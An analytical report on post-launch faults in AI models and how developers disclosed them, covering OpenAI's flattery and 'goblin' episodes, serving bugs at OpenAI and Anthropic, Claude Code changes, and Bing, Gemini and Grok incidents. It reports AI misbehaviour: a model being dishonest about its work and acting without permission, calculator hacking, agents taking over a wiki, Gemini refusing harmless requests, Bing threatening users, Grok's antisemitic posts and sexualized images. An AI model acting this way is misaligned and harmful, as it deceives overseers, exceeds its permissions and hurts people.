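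Later evidence suggests that the promise about launches had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. OpenAI had previously measured behavioral faults of this kind but had not let them directly block a release. Flattery has been harder to remove. After the rollback, Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully solving it would take deeper changes in how developers train models, and OpenAI was still reducing it in GPT-6 in October 2026.

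### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

The habit of mentioning goblins was harmless and much harder to trace. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.1 model gets a personality makeover and superior reasoning skills*, 2025). Users soon complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check.

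Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, as the company later reported in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many goblins as before, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the number of affected conversations is unknown. The company didn't find the increase especially alarming and left it alone. (GPT-5.1 also acquired a deceptive habit known as calculator hacking, which OpenAI studied separately.)

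Goblins became more common again with GPT-5.4, which launched on March 5, 2026. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several preset personalities in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

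Nerdy's instructions partly explained this, since they described a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. But they did not mention goblins, and a third of the goblin mentions came from conversations that weren't using Nerdy.

OpenAI then examined the model's training, using its coding agent Codex to help compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to the answers with those words, which nobody had intended. The figure measures how consistent the preference was but doesn't show how large it was.

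The reward applied only when the model had Nerdy's instructions, so OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without them. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with Nerdy doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers, the rate without it might double from 1 to 2. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

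Training a model on its own answers can strengthen a habit like this. The reward favors a playful style, and some of the playful answers mention goblins. Developers then use good answers from the model as examples in later fine-tuning, which makes it more likely to mention goblins even without the original reward. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

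OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality.

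### Was the habit in GPT-5.5 disclosed?

OpenAI employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex before its release, and the company added an instruction to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted the code for Codex's command-line version on GitHub. It appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

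A line in source code is a poor form of disclosure because it shows what OpenAI did not want the model to write, but not that the model had a recurring fault, how common the fault was or whether ChatGPT had it too. In Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*, a reporter had to infer that the ban was meant to correct an earlier habit. Ordinary users learned nothing from the line, whereas Anthropic warned them about wordiness when it released Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore counts as "not disclosed", though that would change if OpenAI had described the habit in its launch documents.

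This case also shows a weakness in the test, which is based on what the developer told the public rather than what it knew. OpenAI already knew about GPT-5.5's goblin habit at release but had not disclosed it. The habit is better treated as a continuation of the episode that began with GPT-5.1. Counting each model separately would also be awkward, because GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, a few days before OpenAI retired Nerdy, and so never received a fix. This does not affect the count of serious problems, because the habit is level 1.

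### Days for one fault, months for the other

| | GPT-4o flattery (April update) | Goblin habit |
|---|---|---|
| Went live | April 24–25, 2025 | November 12, 2025, possibly earlier |
| First public report | By April 26, 2025 | By March 2026 |
| Acknowledged | By April 26, 2025 | By April 29, 2026 |
| Fixed | Prompt change April 27; rollback around April 29 | Partly, in mid-March 2026; returned with GPT-5.5 |
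| Severity level | 3 | 1 |
| Cause location | Weights, perhaps also instructions | Weights, and Nerdy's instructions |

OpenAI dealt with the April flattery, the more dangerous fault, in less than a week, while the goblin references lasted at least four months before their first partial fix. Severity explains part of the difference, since a company has less reason to hurry over a minor fault. The flattery was also obvious and arrived suddenly with a single update, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. The goblin references increased gradually over several models, and no test score dropped in a way that would have helped engineers trace them to a particular change.

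A serious fault can last just as long when it is less conspicuous, as GPT-4o's milder flattery did. About 19 weeks passed between the March update and the launch of GPT-5, slightly more than between GPT-5.1's launch and Nerdy's retirement.

### Which faults get a postmortem

OpenAI wrote both postmortems after the faults had attracted wide attention. The programmer Willison (2025) called the company's first post about GPT-4o relatively thin and found it more notable that the post existed. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, the company explained the mentions of goblins after days of speculation by users and one day after Wired reported on the instruction in Codex. OpenAI had known about the rise in these mentions since November.

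Published postmortems can't show how often training goes wrong, because the share of training faults that companies explain in public is unknown. Two postmortems could mean four faults if a company explains half of them, or twenty if it explains one in ten. Developers are probably least likely to publish a postmortem for a fault that nobody else has noticed. Two detailed postmortems from OpenAI are also no evidence that its models have more training faults than those of a company that publishes none.

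Developers also choose what to include in their postmortems. OpenAI's postmortem on GPT-4o did not mention the Slack channel or HH's effect on daily return visits. Both became public through reporters' interviews about seven months later. The postmortem also left out the flattery in the restored version, although Altman's post on X about "the last couple of" updates had pointed to it. Georgetown Law listed further gaps, including who had approved the update, how it had scored on internal tests and what score OpenAI required for release. The explanation of the cause is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the training data.

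OpenAI has since begun to publish more. In September 2026, after independent researchers reported that its AI agents had written to outside websites, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On September 16 it released a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Pearl (2026) noted in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that the company now intends to publish such reports sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed the behavior. Under that policy, OpenAI might have reported the goblins in November if it had considered them concerning enough.

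The company still decides whether to disclose a fault. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but other misbehavior may fit neither category, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If OpenAI withdrew an update that made a model flatter users before anyone could document an injury, it might not have to report it.

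## Developers' postmortems of faults in serving and product settings

A model can begin to misbehave without any change to its weights. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT started giving users nonsense in place of answers. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a notice on the company's status page, an update meant to improve the service had introduced a bug into the step that picks each token. Software handles tokens as numbers, and ChatGPT was picking slightly wrong numbers, so the resulting words made no sense together. The kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), were giving wrong results on certain GPU configurations.

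OpenAI announced at 23:40 UTC that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. Its status page says ChatGPT was back to normal at 7:14 UTC the next morning, about seven and a half hours after the first notice. Gizmodo reported that this happened at 11:14 a.m. in New York, which would be sixteen and a half hours after the notice. OpenAI didn't publish the share of traffic affected, name the models or explain why its tests had missed the bug. A fault confined to certain GPU configurations would not show up in tests run only on others.

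### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Eighteen months later, Anthropic had a harder case because three bugs overlapped. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A bug can therefore affect only some of the customers using the same model.

On August 5, Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers. At first the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but on August 29 a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share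 peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of users is higher than the share of requests because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 50 would have about a one-in-three chance of being affected. But the errors were clustered, because once a wrong server had answered someone, it was likely to get that person's next messages too. Some people therefore had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

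Anthropic ran regular quality tests, but it did not continuously test the live systems where the misrouting happened. It began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on its own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16. The Bedrock rollout was still under way when the company published its postmortem on September 17.

The corrupted characters came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on its TPU servers on August 25. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that almost never belonged in the text, which produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters as well as obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic was affected, only that the fault reached "a small subset of users". It later added a check for out-of-place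 characters to its deployment process, which apparently had none before.

In December 2024, Anthropic had found an earlier bug in the step that chooses Claude's next word. Claude calculates probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for TPUs could convert part of the work to a more exact 32-bit format for speed. Different steps then gave different results for which word was most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. That bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

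An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a model is completing "In Celsius, water boils at" and gives "100" a probability of 0.90, "212" a probability of 0.06, "90" a probability of 0.02, and everything else 0.02 in total. If "100" drops out, the software draws from what remains, and the chance of "212" becomes

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 60%

The chance of "90" rises from one in fifty to one in five. The model's weights still give the right answer by far the highest probability, but the user never sees that answer.

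Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller models, and rolled back the change there on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing complaints consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by this bug either. The bug was hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on factors that should have been irrelevant, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

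Some of the reasons for the delay applied to all three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the company's benchmarks did not show the decline users described. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed across platforms, which made the complaints look random.

Experiments on a small open model suggest another reason why average scores miss such faults. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared nine ways of running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Changing only the batch size altered the model's top-ranked next token on 1.0% of prompts. The changes clustered on prompts where two tokens were almost tied, so a test that averages over many prompts can pass software that fails on these.

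Anthropic's first public notices were narrower than its final account. On August 29 it acknowledged that Opus 4.1 had given some users malformed or less intelligent answers between August 25 and 28, and that Opus 4 had the same problem. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the notice, shows that the company marked the incident resolved early on August 30. This was correct for the two Opus models, but the corruption in Sonnet 4 lasted three more days and the worst hour of misrouting was still to come. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of Anthropic status updates in September, listed Sonnet 4 among the models with the word-choice bug, but in its postmortem eight days later the company described this as only a possibility. Dating faults from status pages alone will therefore get some of the models and end dates wrong.

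### Three changes to Claude Code, spring 2026

The spring 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the program that manages a coding session and sends requests to the model. They also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic did not say what share of each product's traffic they affected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind, and people soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default.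 It reversed the change on April 7 and later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

The caching fault was an ordinary programming error with odd consequences. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also caches a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. If a user leaves the session idle, the cached copy expires and the next request has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team on an extreme case, in which a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens and uses up a large part of their allowance with one message.

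To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided on March 26 to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it again at every later turn, keeping only the latest block. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done anything, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and strange tool choices. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

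The error got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments masked it when staff tried to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the error on April 10. It later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

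The line in the system prompt was in place for the shortest time. Released with Opus 4.7 on April 16, it limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

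A drop of that size is easy to miss even with the right test. Suppose a model passes 70% of the questions on a coding test and a bad instruction lowers this to 67%. With 500 questions in each run, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two scores by about 2.9 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. Each run would need about 1,900 questions before a 3-point drop was twice the size of the chance variation. Using the same questions in both runs reduces that variation, but not always enough to detect the drop.

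One Reddit user claimed that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after April 20, according to InfoQ. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which are different from the numerical limits that Anthropic said it had removed. Both accounts can be right, and other instructions may have kept shortening Claude's work. InfoQ took the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of better output is weak evidence for it.

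Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for changes that might reduce the models' intelligence.

### Severity and cause location

| Fault | Live | Acknowledged | Models confirmed | Level | Cause location |
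|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled ChatGPT answers | February 20–21, 2024 | February 20, 2024 | Not named | 2 | Serving software |
| Misrouted requests | August 5 – September 4, 2025 | By September 9, 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 2 | Serving software |
| Corrupted characters | August 25 – September 2, 2025 | August 29, 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 | Serving software |
| Faulty word choice | August 26 – September 12, 2025 | By September 9, 2025 | Haiku 3.5 | 2 | Serving software |
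| Lower default effort | March 4 – April 7, 2026 | By April 23, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 2 | Product settings |
| Lost reasoning | March 26 – April 10, 2026 | By April 23, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 2 | Product software |
| Length limits | April 16–20, 2026 | By April 23, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 2 | Instructions |

All seven are level 2, though two are close to a boundary. The garbled answers are close to level 1 because they were so plainly wrong that nobody was likely to rely on them, but they made ChatGPT useless for work for some hours. The lost reasoning is closest to level 3 because a coding agent can delete files and run commands, and one without its earlier reasoning might destroy something valuable. However, Anthropic described only wasted effort and odd behavior, not destroyed work.

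So none of these seven faults is serious, but other serving and product faults could be. For example, a system prompt containing a wrong drug dose would be a level 3 fault even if the model's weights were perfect.

The lower default effort is also a doubtful case because Anthropic told users about the change and its purpose in a message inside the product. A strict reading of the disclosure test would exclude it, so it belongs in an upper estimate. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time, two months earlier, does not raise this doubt because it was unannounced.

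### Counting faults that overlap

In each of its two postmortems, Anthropic traced a single run of problems to three causes. Here, two faults count as separate episodes if they have different causes and the developer could have fixed one without fixing the other, even if they overlapped in time or drew similar complaints. If the developer identifies no separate causes, the whole run of problems counts as one episode.

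A fault that affects several models counts as one episode, but each model in which the developer confirmed it counts as affected in the base rate. The 2025 postmortem therefore covers three episodes and four confirmed models, with Opus 3 as a probable fifth. The 2026 postmortem covers three episodes, or two if the change in default effort is excluded, and three models either way.

Complaints are harder to separate than the bugs themselves. Only the misrouting bug was live in early August 2025, so any of the first complaints that month that stemmed from one of the three bugs must have stemmed from that one. Some were probably ordinary dissatisfaction, since more than 99% of Sonnet 4 requests were being routed correctly. By the end of August all three bugs were active, and a post saying that Claude had "got worse" could refer to any of them.

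Under this rule, a developer that explains more will appear to have had more faults. On November 4, 2025, Anthropic reported that a small fraction of Haiku 4.5's outputs had been degraded since the previous afternoon and that it had deployed a fix, according to a notice copied by IsDown. The notice gave no cause, so the incident counts as one episode, although three bugs could have been behind it. A count of episodes should therefore appear alongside a count of runs of trouble. The two Anthropic postmortems cover five or six episodes but only two runs.

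OpenAI investigated Codex after complaints grew around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that a group of engineers had worked on nothing else for a week and found several problems but no single large fault. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. Long sessions lost accuracy because Codex repeatedly replaced the conversation with a summary of it.

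Under the rule above, the language switching counts as one episode, at level 2 because it spoiled some answers. The older hardware may count as a second, though a "slight" difference that only statistical analysis could detect may not be a behavioral problem. The loss of accuracy in long sessions is better seen as a limitation that OpenAI reduced. The remaining complaints do not add to the count. Some may have been wrong, and others may have had causes that nobody found.

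### Whether these are faults of the model

Willison wrote of the Claude Code faults that "the models themselves were not to blame", and there is a good case for leaving such faults out of a count of model problems. Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February 2026, and no test of the model before then could have found a bug that Anthropic wrote in March. The bug is evidence about the company's software engineering, not about how well it trains or examines its models. Also, someone who copied the weights of Opus 4.6 would have got any faults that came from training, but none of the three Claude Code faults.

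The case for including these faults is that people use models only through software, and a programmer whose assistant forgets what it was doing has the same problem whichever layer is at fault. Outsiders usually cannot tell the layers apart. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting changes in models served by API. It deliberately treats new weights, new instructions and new serving software alike, because any of them could make an application less reliable. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* goes further and argues that the same weights run through different programs are, in practice, different models. Willison himself had described the August 2025 fault in Opus 4.1 as "a genuine model degradation". The two descriptions are compatible if the software that runs the calculation is part of the model and the program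 around it is not, but that is a subtle distinction to expect users to make.

Counting only problems in the weights would also let developers exclude problems by defining the model narrowly. In the Claude Code postmortem, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", but it also reported deliberately changing a default setting after its own tests had linked the change to slightly less intelligent results. Both statements can be true only if the default setting isn't part of the model, and most paying customers would probably say it is.

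A frozen copy of a model still needs software to run it, and that software has its own bugs, so the argument from frozen copies is weaker than it looks. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular free programs for serving models. These errors make answers worse without producing an error message. One bug in vLLM lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing the wrong explanation. When asked to add up a $29 sandwich order, the model gave the total as $100. The weights were fine, and a reference program running them got the sum right.

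A downloaded copy may not even have the same weights. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared five programs for running small models and had to treat one, Ollama, separately because it loads a converted version of the weights from its own library. Developers of open models have noticed the problem, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests that outside hosts can run to check that they are serving the company's models correctly. The tests take about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

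The sensible course is to count these faults, record the cause location of each, and give the total with and without them. The total for all layers answers the question of how often the public meets bad behavior after a launch. The total for the weights alone is the better guide to what a stolen or downloaded copy would contain. (The share of all episodes that lay outside the weights comes with the combined count.)

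A business that had pinned Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in August 2025 still depended on Anthropic's servers, so the misrouting and corrupted characters could affect it too.

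## Episodes known from press reports and short company statements

OpenAI and Anthropic explained several of their faults at length. The public learned of many other episodes from users' screenshots and news reports, and the companies responded with a few paragraphs or a post on X. Most of the dates in these cases are fairly reliable because of timestamps, but the causes are harder to establish.

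### Galactica

In mid-November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta promoted it as able to summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to VentureBeat (2023). Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* reported that users were posting false and racist articles within hours, including one that described a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Researchers writing in The Conversation asked it about their own fields and found that it used the right vocabulary but mixed up related algorithms.

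Meta took the demo offline on November 17, two or three days after it opened. In its notice, which *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces, Meta thanked people for trying the demo but gave no reason for closing it. Staff later gave several reasons. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "vitriol on Twitter" had distressed the team. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta wanted to avoid misleading people, who had expected a product when the company was offering a research project. A team member whom Willison (2023) quotes said that the eight people who built Galactica were overstretched and had released a "demo of a base model without checks". A base model has had only the first stage of training, in text prediction, so the fault lay in the model's weights, and little was in place to catch bad output.

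Galactica falls outside the count because it came out two weeks before ChatGPT and Meta had built it for science, not general use. It would also be hard to classify. The demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination (confident invention), and its website warned that false output might sound authentic. Those warnings are much more specific than a notice that a model can make mistakes, so Meta had arguably disclosed the invented science, though not the racism. Most of the bad output was level 2. The crushed-glass article could be level 3, although whoever requested it was probably joking.

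### Bing and its limits on conversation length

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people on a preview list. The Associated Press reporter O'Brien wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot might insult the looks of people who crossed it, threaten their reputations or compare them to Hitler. It also tried to persuade some users to leave their spouses. According to GeekWire, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation with the chatbot on February 16 that he said had kept him awake.

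Microsoft had acknowledged the problem the night before. Its post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but also that Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone Microsoft had not intended in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone. The company thought most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

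On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns (a turn is a question and a reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. O'Brien, Ee and Williams later included such limits on frequency in their toolbox. The change cut off the conversations in which the model misbehaved, without changing the model. It had little effect on people who wanted a quick answer, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found one within five turns. The company raised the limits to six and 60 within a week, and to ten and 120 on March 8, when an executive quoted by Digital Trends (2023) credited steady engineering progress.

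The fault may have been older than the preview. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude chatbot called Sidney, as Willison (2023) pointed out when the post resurfaced. When the user argued that a rival robot was better, the chatbot answered, "You are irrelevant and doomed." A second user on the thread described similar trouble in December, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* (2023). Microsoft said that its tests in India had begun in late 2020 with earlier models, so these users may have been talking to a different model that behaved similarly. The limits came about ten days after the preview began, but 86 days after the first public report if that complaint concerns the same fault.

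Bing's hostility recurred, and Microsoft changed the product in response. The company had warned that Bing would get some facts wrong but had not mentioned belligerence. The episode is near the bottom of level 3. Most people found the insults funny or creepy, but Bing also told the Indian user "No one will care about you or help you", which could do real damage to someone already in distress. Microsoft did not say where the problem originated, but the explanation about tone suggests it was in the model's weights.

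It is difficult to decide which model the Bing episode should count against. Microsoft confirmed in mid-March that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. The chatbot's hostility therefore appeared, and Microsoft limited it, before OpenAI launched GPT-4 under its own name. Microsoft had admitted people from more than 169 countries to the preview, and the press treated the chatbot as a released product, but a preview for selected people is not strictly a launch. The episode should therefore count against GPT-4 only in an upper estimate.

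### Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that some of the results were historically absurd, including Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and that the app appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google turned off the feature on February 22, about three weeks after launch.

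The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests. Google could have fixed either fault without the other, so they count as two episodes in the same incident. Both are level 2 because they made the pictures misleading or unavailable.

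"Tuning" could mean training, written instructions or software that rewrites a request before the image generator receives it. Raghavan also wrote that the excess caution had developed "over time". A model with fixed weights does not become more cautious on its own, so Google must have changed something, either during development or in the three weeks after launch.

The pictures came from Imagen 2, which only makes images and so is not a frontier model as defined here. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from the company's underlying models. The two episodes were therefore problems with the app, and counting them in a base rate for models would require a looser inclusion rule.

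### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people tag it in posts on the social network X.

Grok's first widely reported fault of 2025 was an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. X users found in February that Grok had been following it when they asked to see the model's reasoning. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The engineer said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The episode passes the three tests at level 2.

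In the early hours of May 14, someone changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which Czopek found no evidence. News articles appeared the same day. On May 15 or 16, xAI said in a statement, which IT-Online reproduced, that an unauthorized change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to tighten its reviews and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, but it did not publish the altered wording.

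The May replies are level 2. They were false or irrelevant, and in a conversation about baseball they were too odd to persuade many people. Around the same time, Grok wrote that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible. Because no separate cause has been identified, both kinds of reply count as one episode.

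### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company published new instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid well-supported claims that were "politically incorrect". By the morning of July 8, users were complaining of a tilt to the right, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

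Other replies that day were much worse. Grok wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in left-wing activism, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with them, and called itself "MechaHitler". When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Users told Grok that it had misidentified the woman it was attacking. CBS News reported that Grok admitted the error several times and then returned to the antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation.

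xAI acknowledged the posts that evening and gave its full explanation late on July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had brought old, discarded instructions back into use. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, Grok echoed whatever extremism was already in a thread.

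The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8. xAI said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before it stopped them. The company had promised constant monitoring two months earlier. After the shutdown, xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it.

The episode is level 3 because public calls for persecution that were linked to a misidentified person could plausibly lead to abuse of a real person. The cause location is the instructions, although a software change added them.

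Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9, and two new faults appeared within a week. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found jokes about the previous day's posts and might answer "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it searched for what Musk had written. xAI's instructions did not tell it to do this. The company said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should align itself with its maker. Willison (2025) documented that xAI had added instructions against both behaviors by July 15. The surname fault is level 1. The opinion searches are level 2, because someone asking about immigration would not expect the answer to depend on Musk's posts.

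### Sexualized images of real people

From late December 2025, people on X could post a photograph of someone and ask Grok to undress them. The victims included celebrities, politicians and other women, and the images were often made from ordinary photos posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Some victims were children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and reports that Grok made, and X spread, at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

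This is a level 4 episode. The image was itself the abuse, and Grok published it under its own name, so the link between Grok and the abuse is clear without an inquiry.

Vergnolle placed the behavior in late 2025 and early 2026, which suggests X restricted it within weeks or a few months. On that basis, the episode passes the third test. The cause could lie in the filters, the weights or both, because a filter could have blocked the request or the finished picture, and better training could have made the model refuse.

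The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In Vergnolle's view, that duty should have helped prevent the scandal, and the investigation tests whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools. The ban took effect in early December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. A €120 million fine that the EU imposed on X in late 2025 was unrelated to Grok.

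### Dates, severity and cause location

| Episode | Went live | First public report | Acknowledged | Fixed or withdrawn | Level | Cause location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica: false and racist articles | November 14–15, 2022 | Within hours | November 17, 2022 | November 17, 2022 | 2, possibly 3 | Weights |
| Bing: hostility | By early February 2023 | November 23, 2022, in a test | February 15, 2023 | February 17, 2023 | 3 | Probably weights |
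| Gemini: images of people (two faults) | About February 1, 2024 | By February 22, 2024 | By February 22, 2024 | February 22, 2024 | 2 | Not stated |
| Grok: ignored sources | By February 23, 2025 | By February 23, 2025 | February 23, 2025 | By February 23, 2025 | 2 | Instructions |
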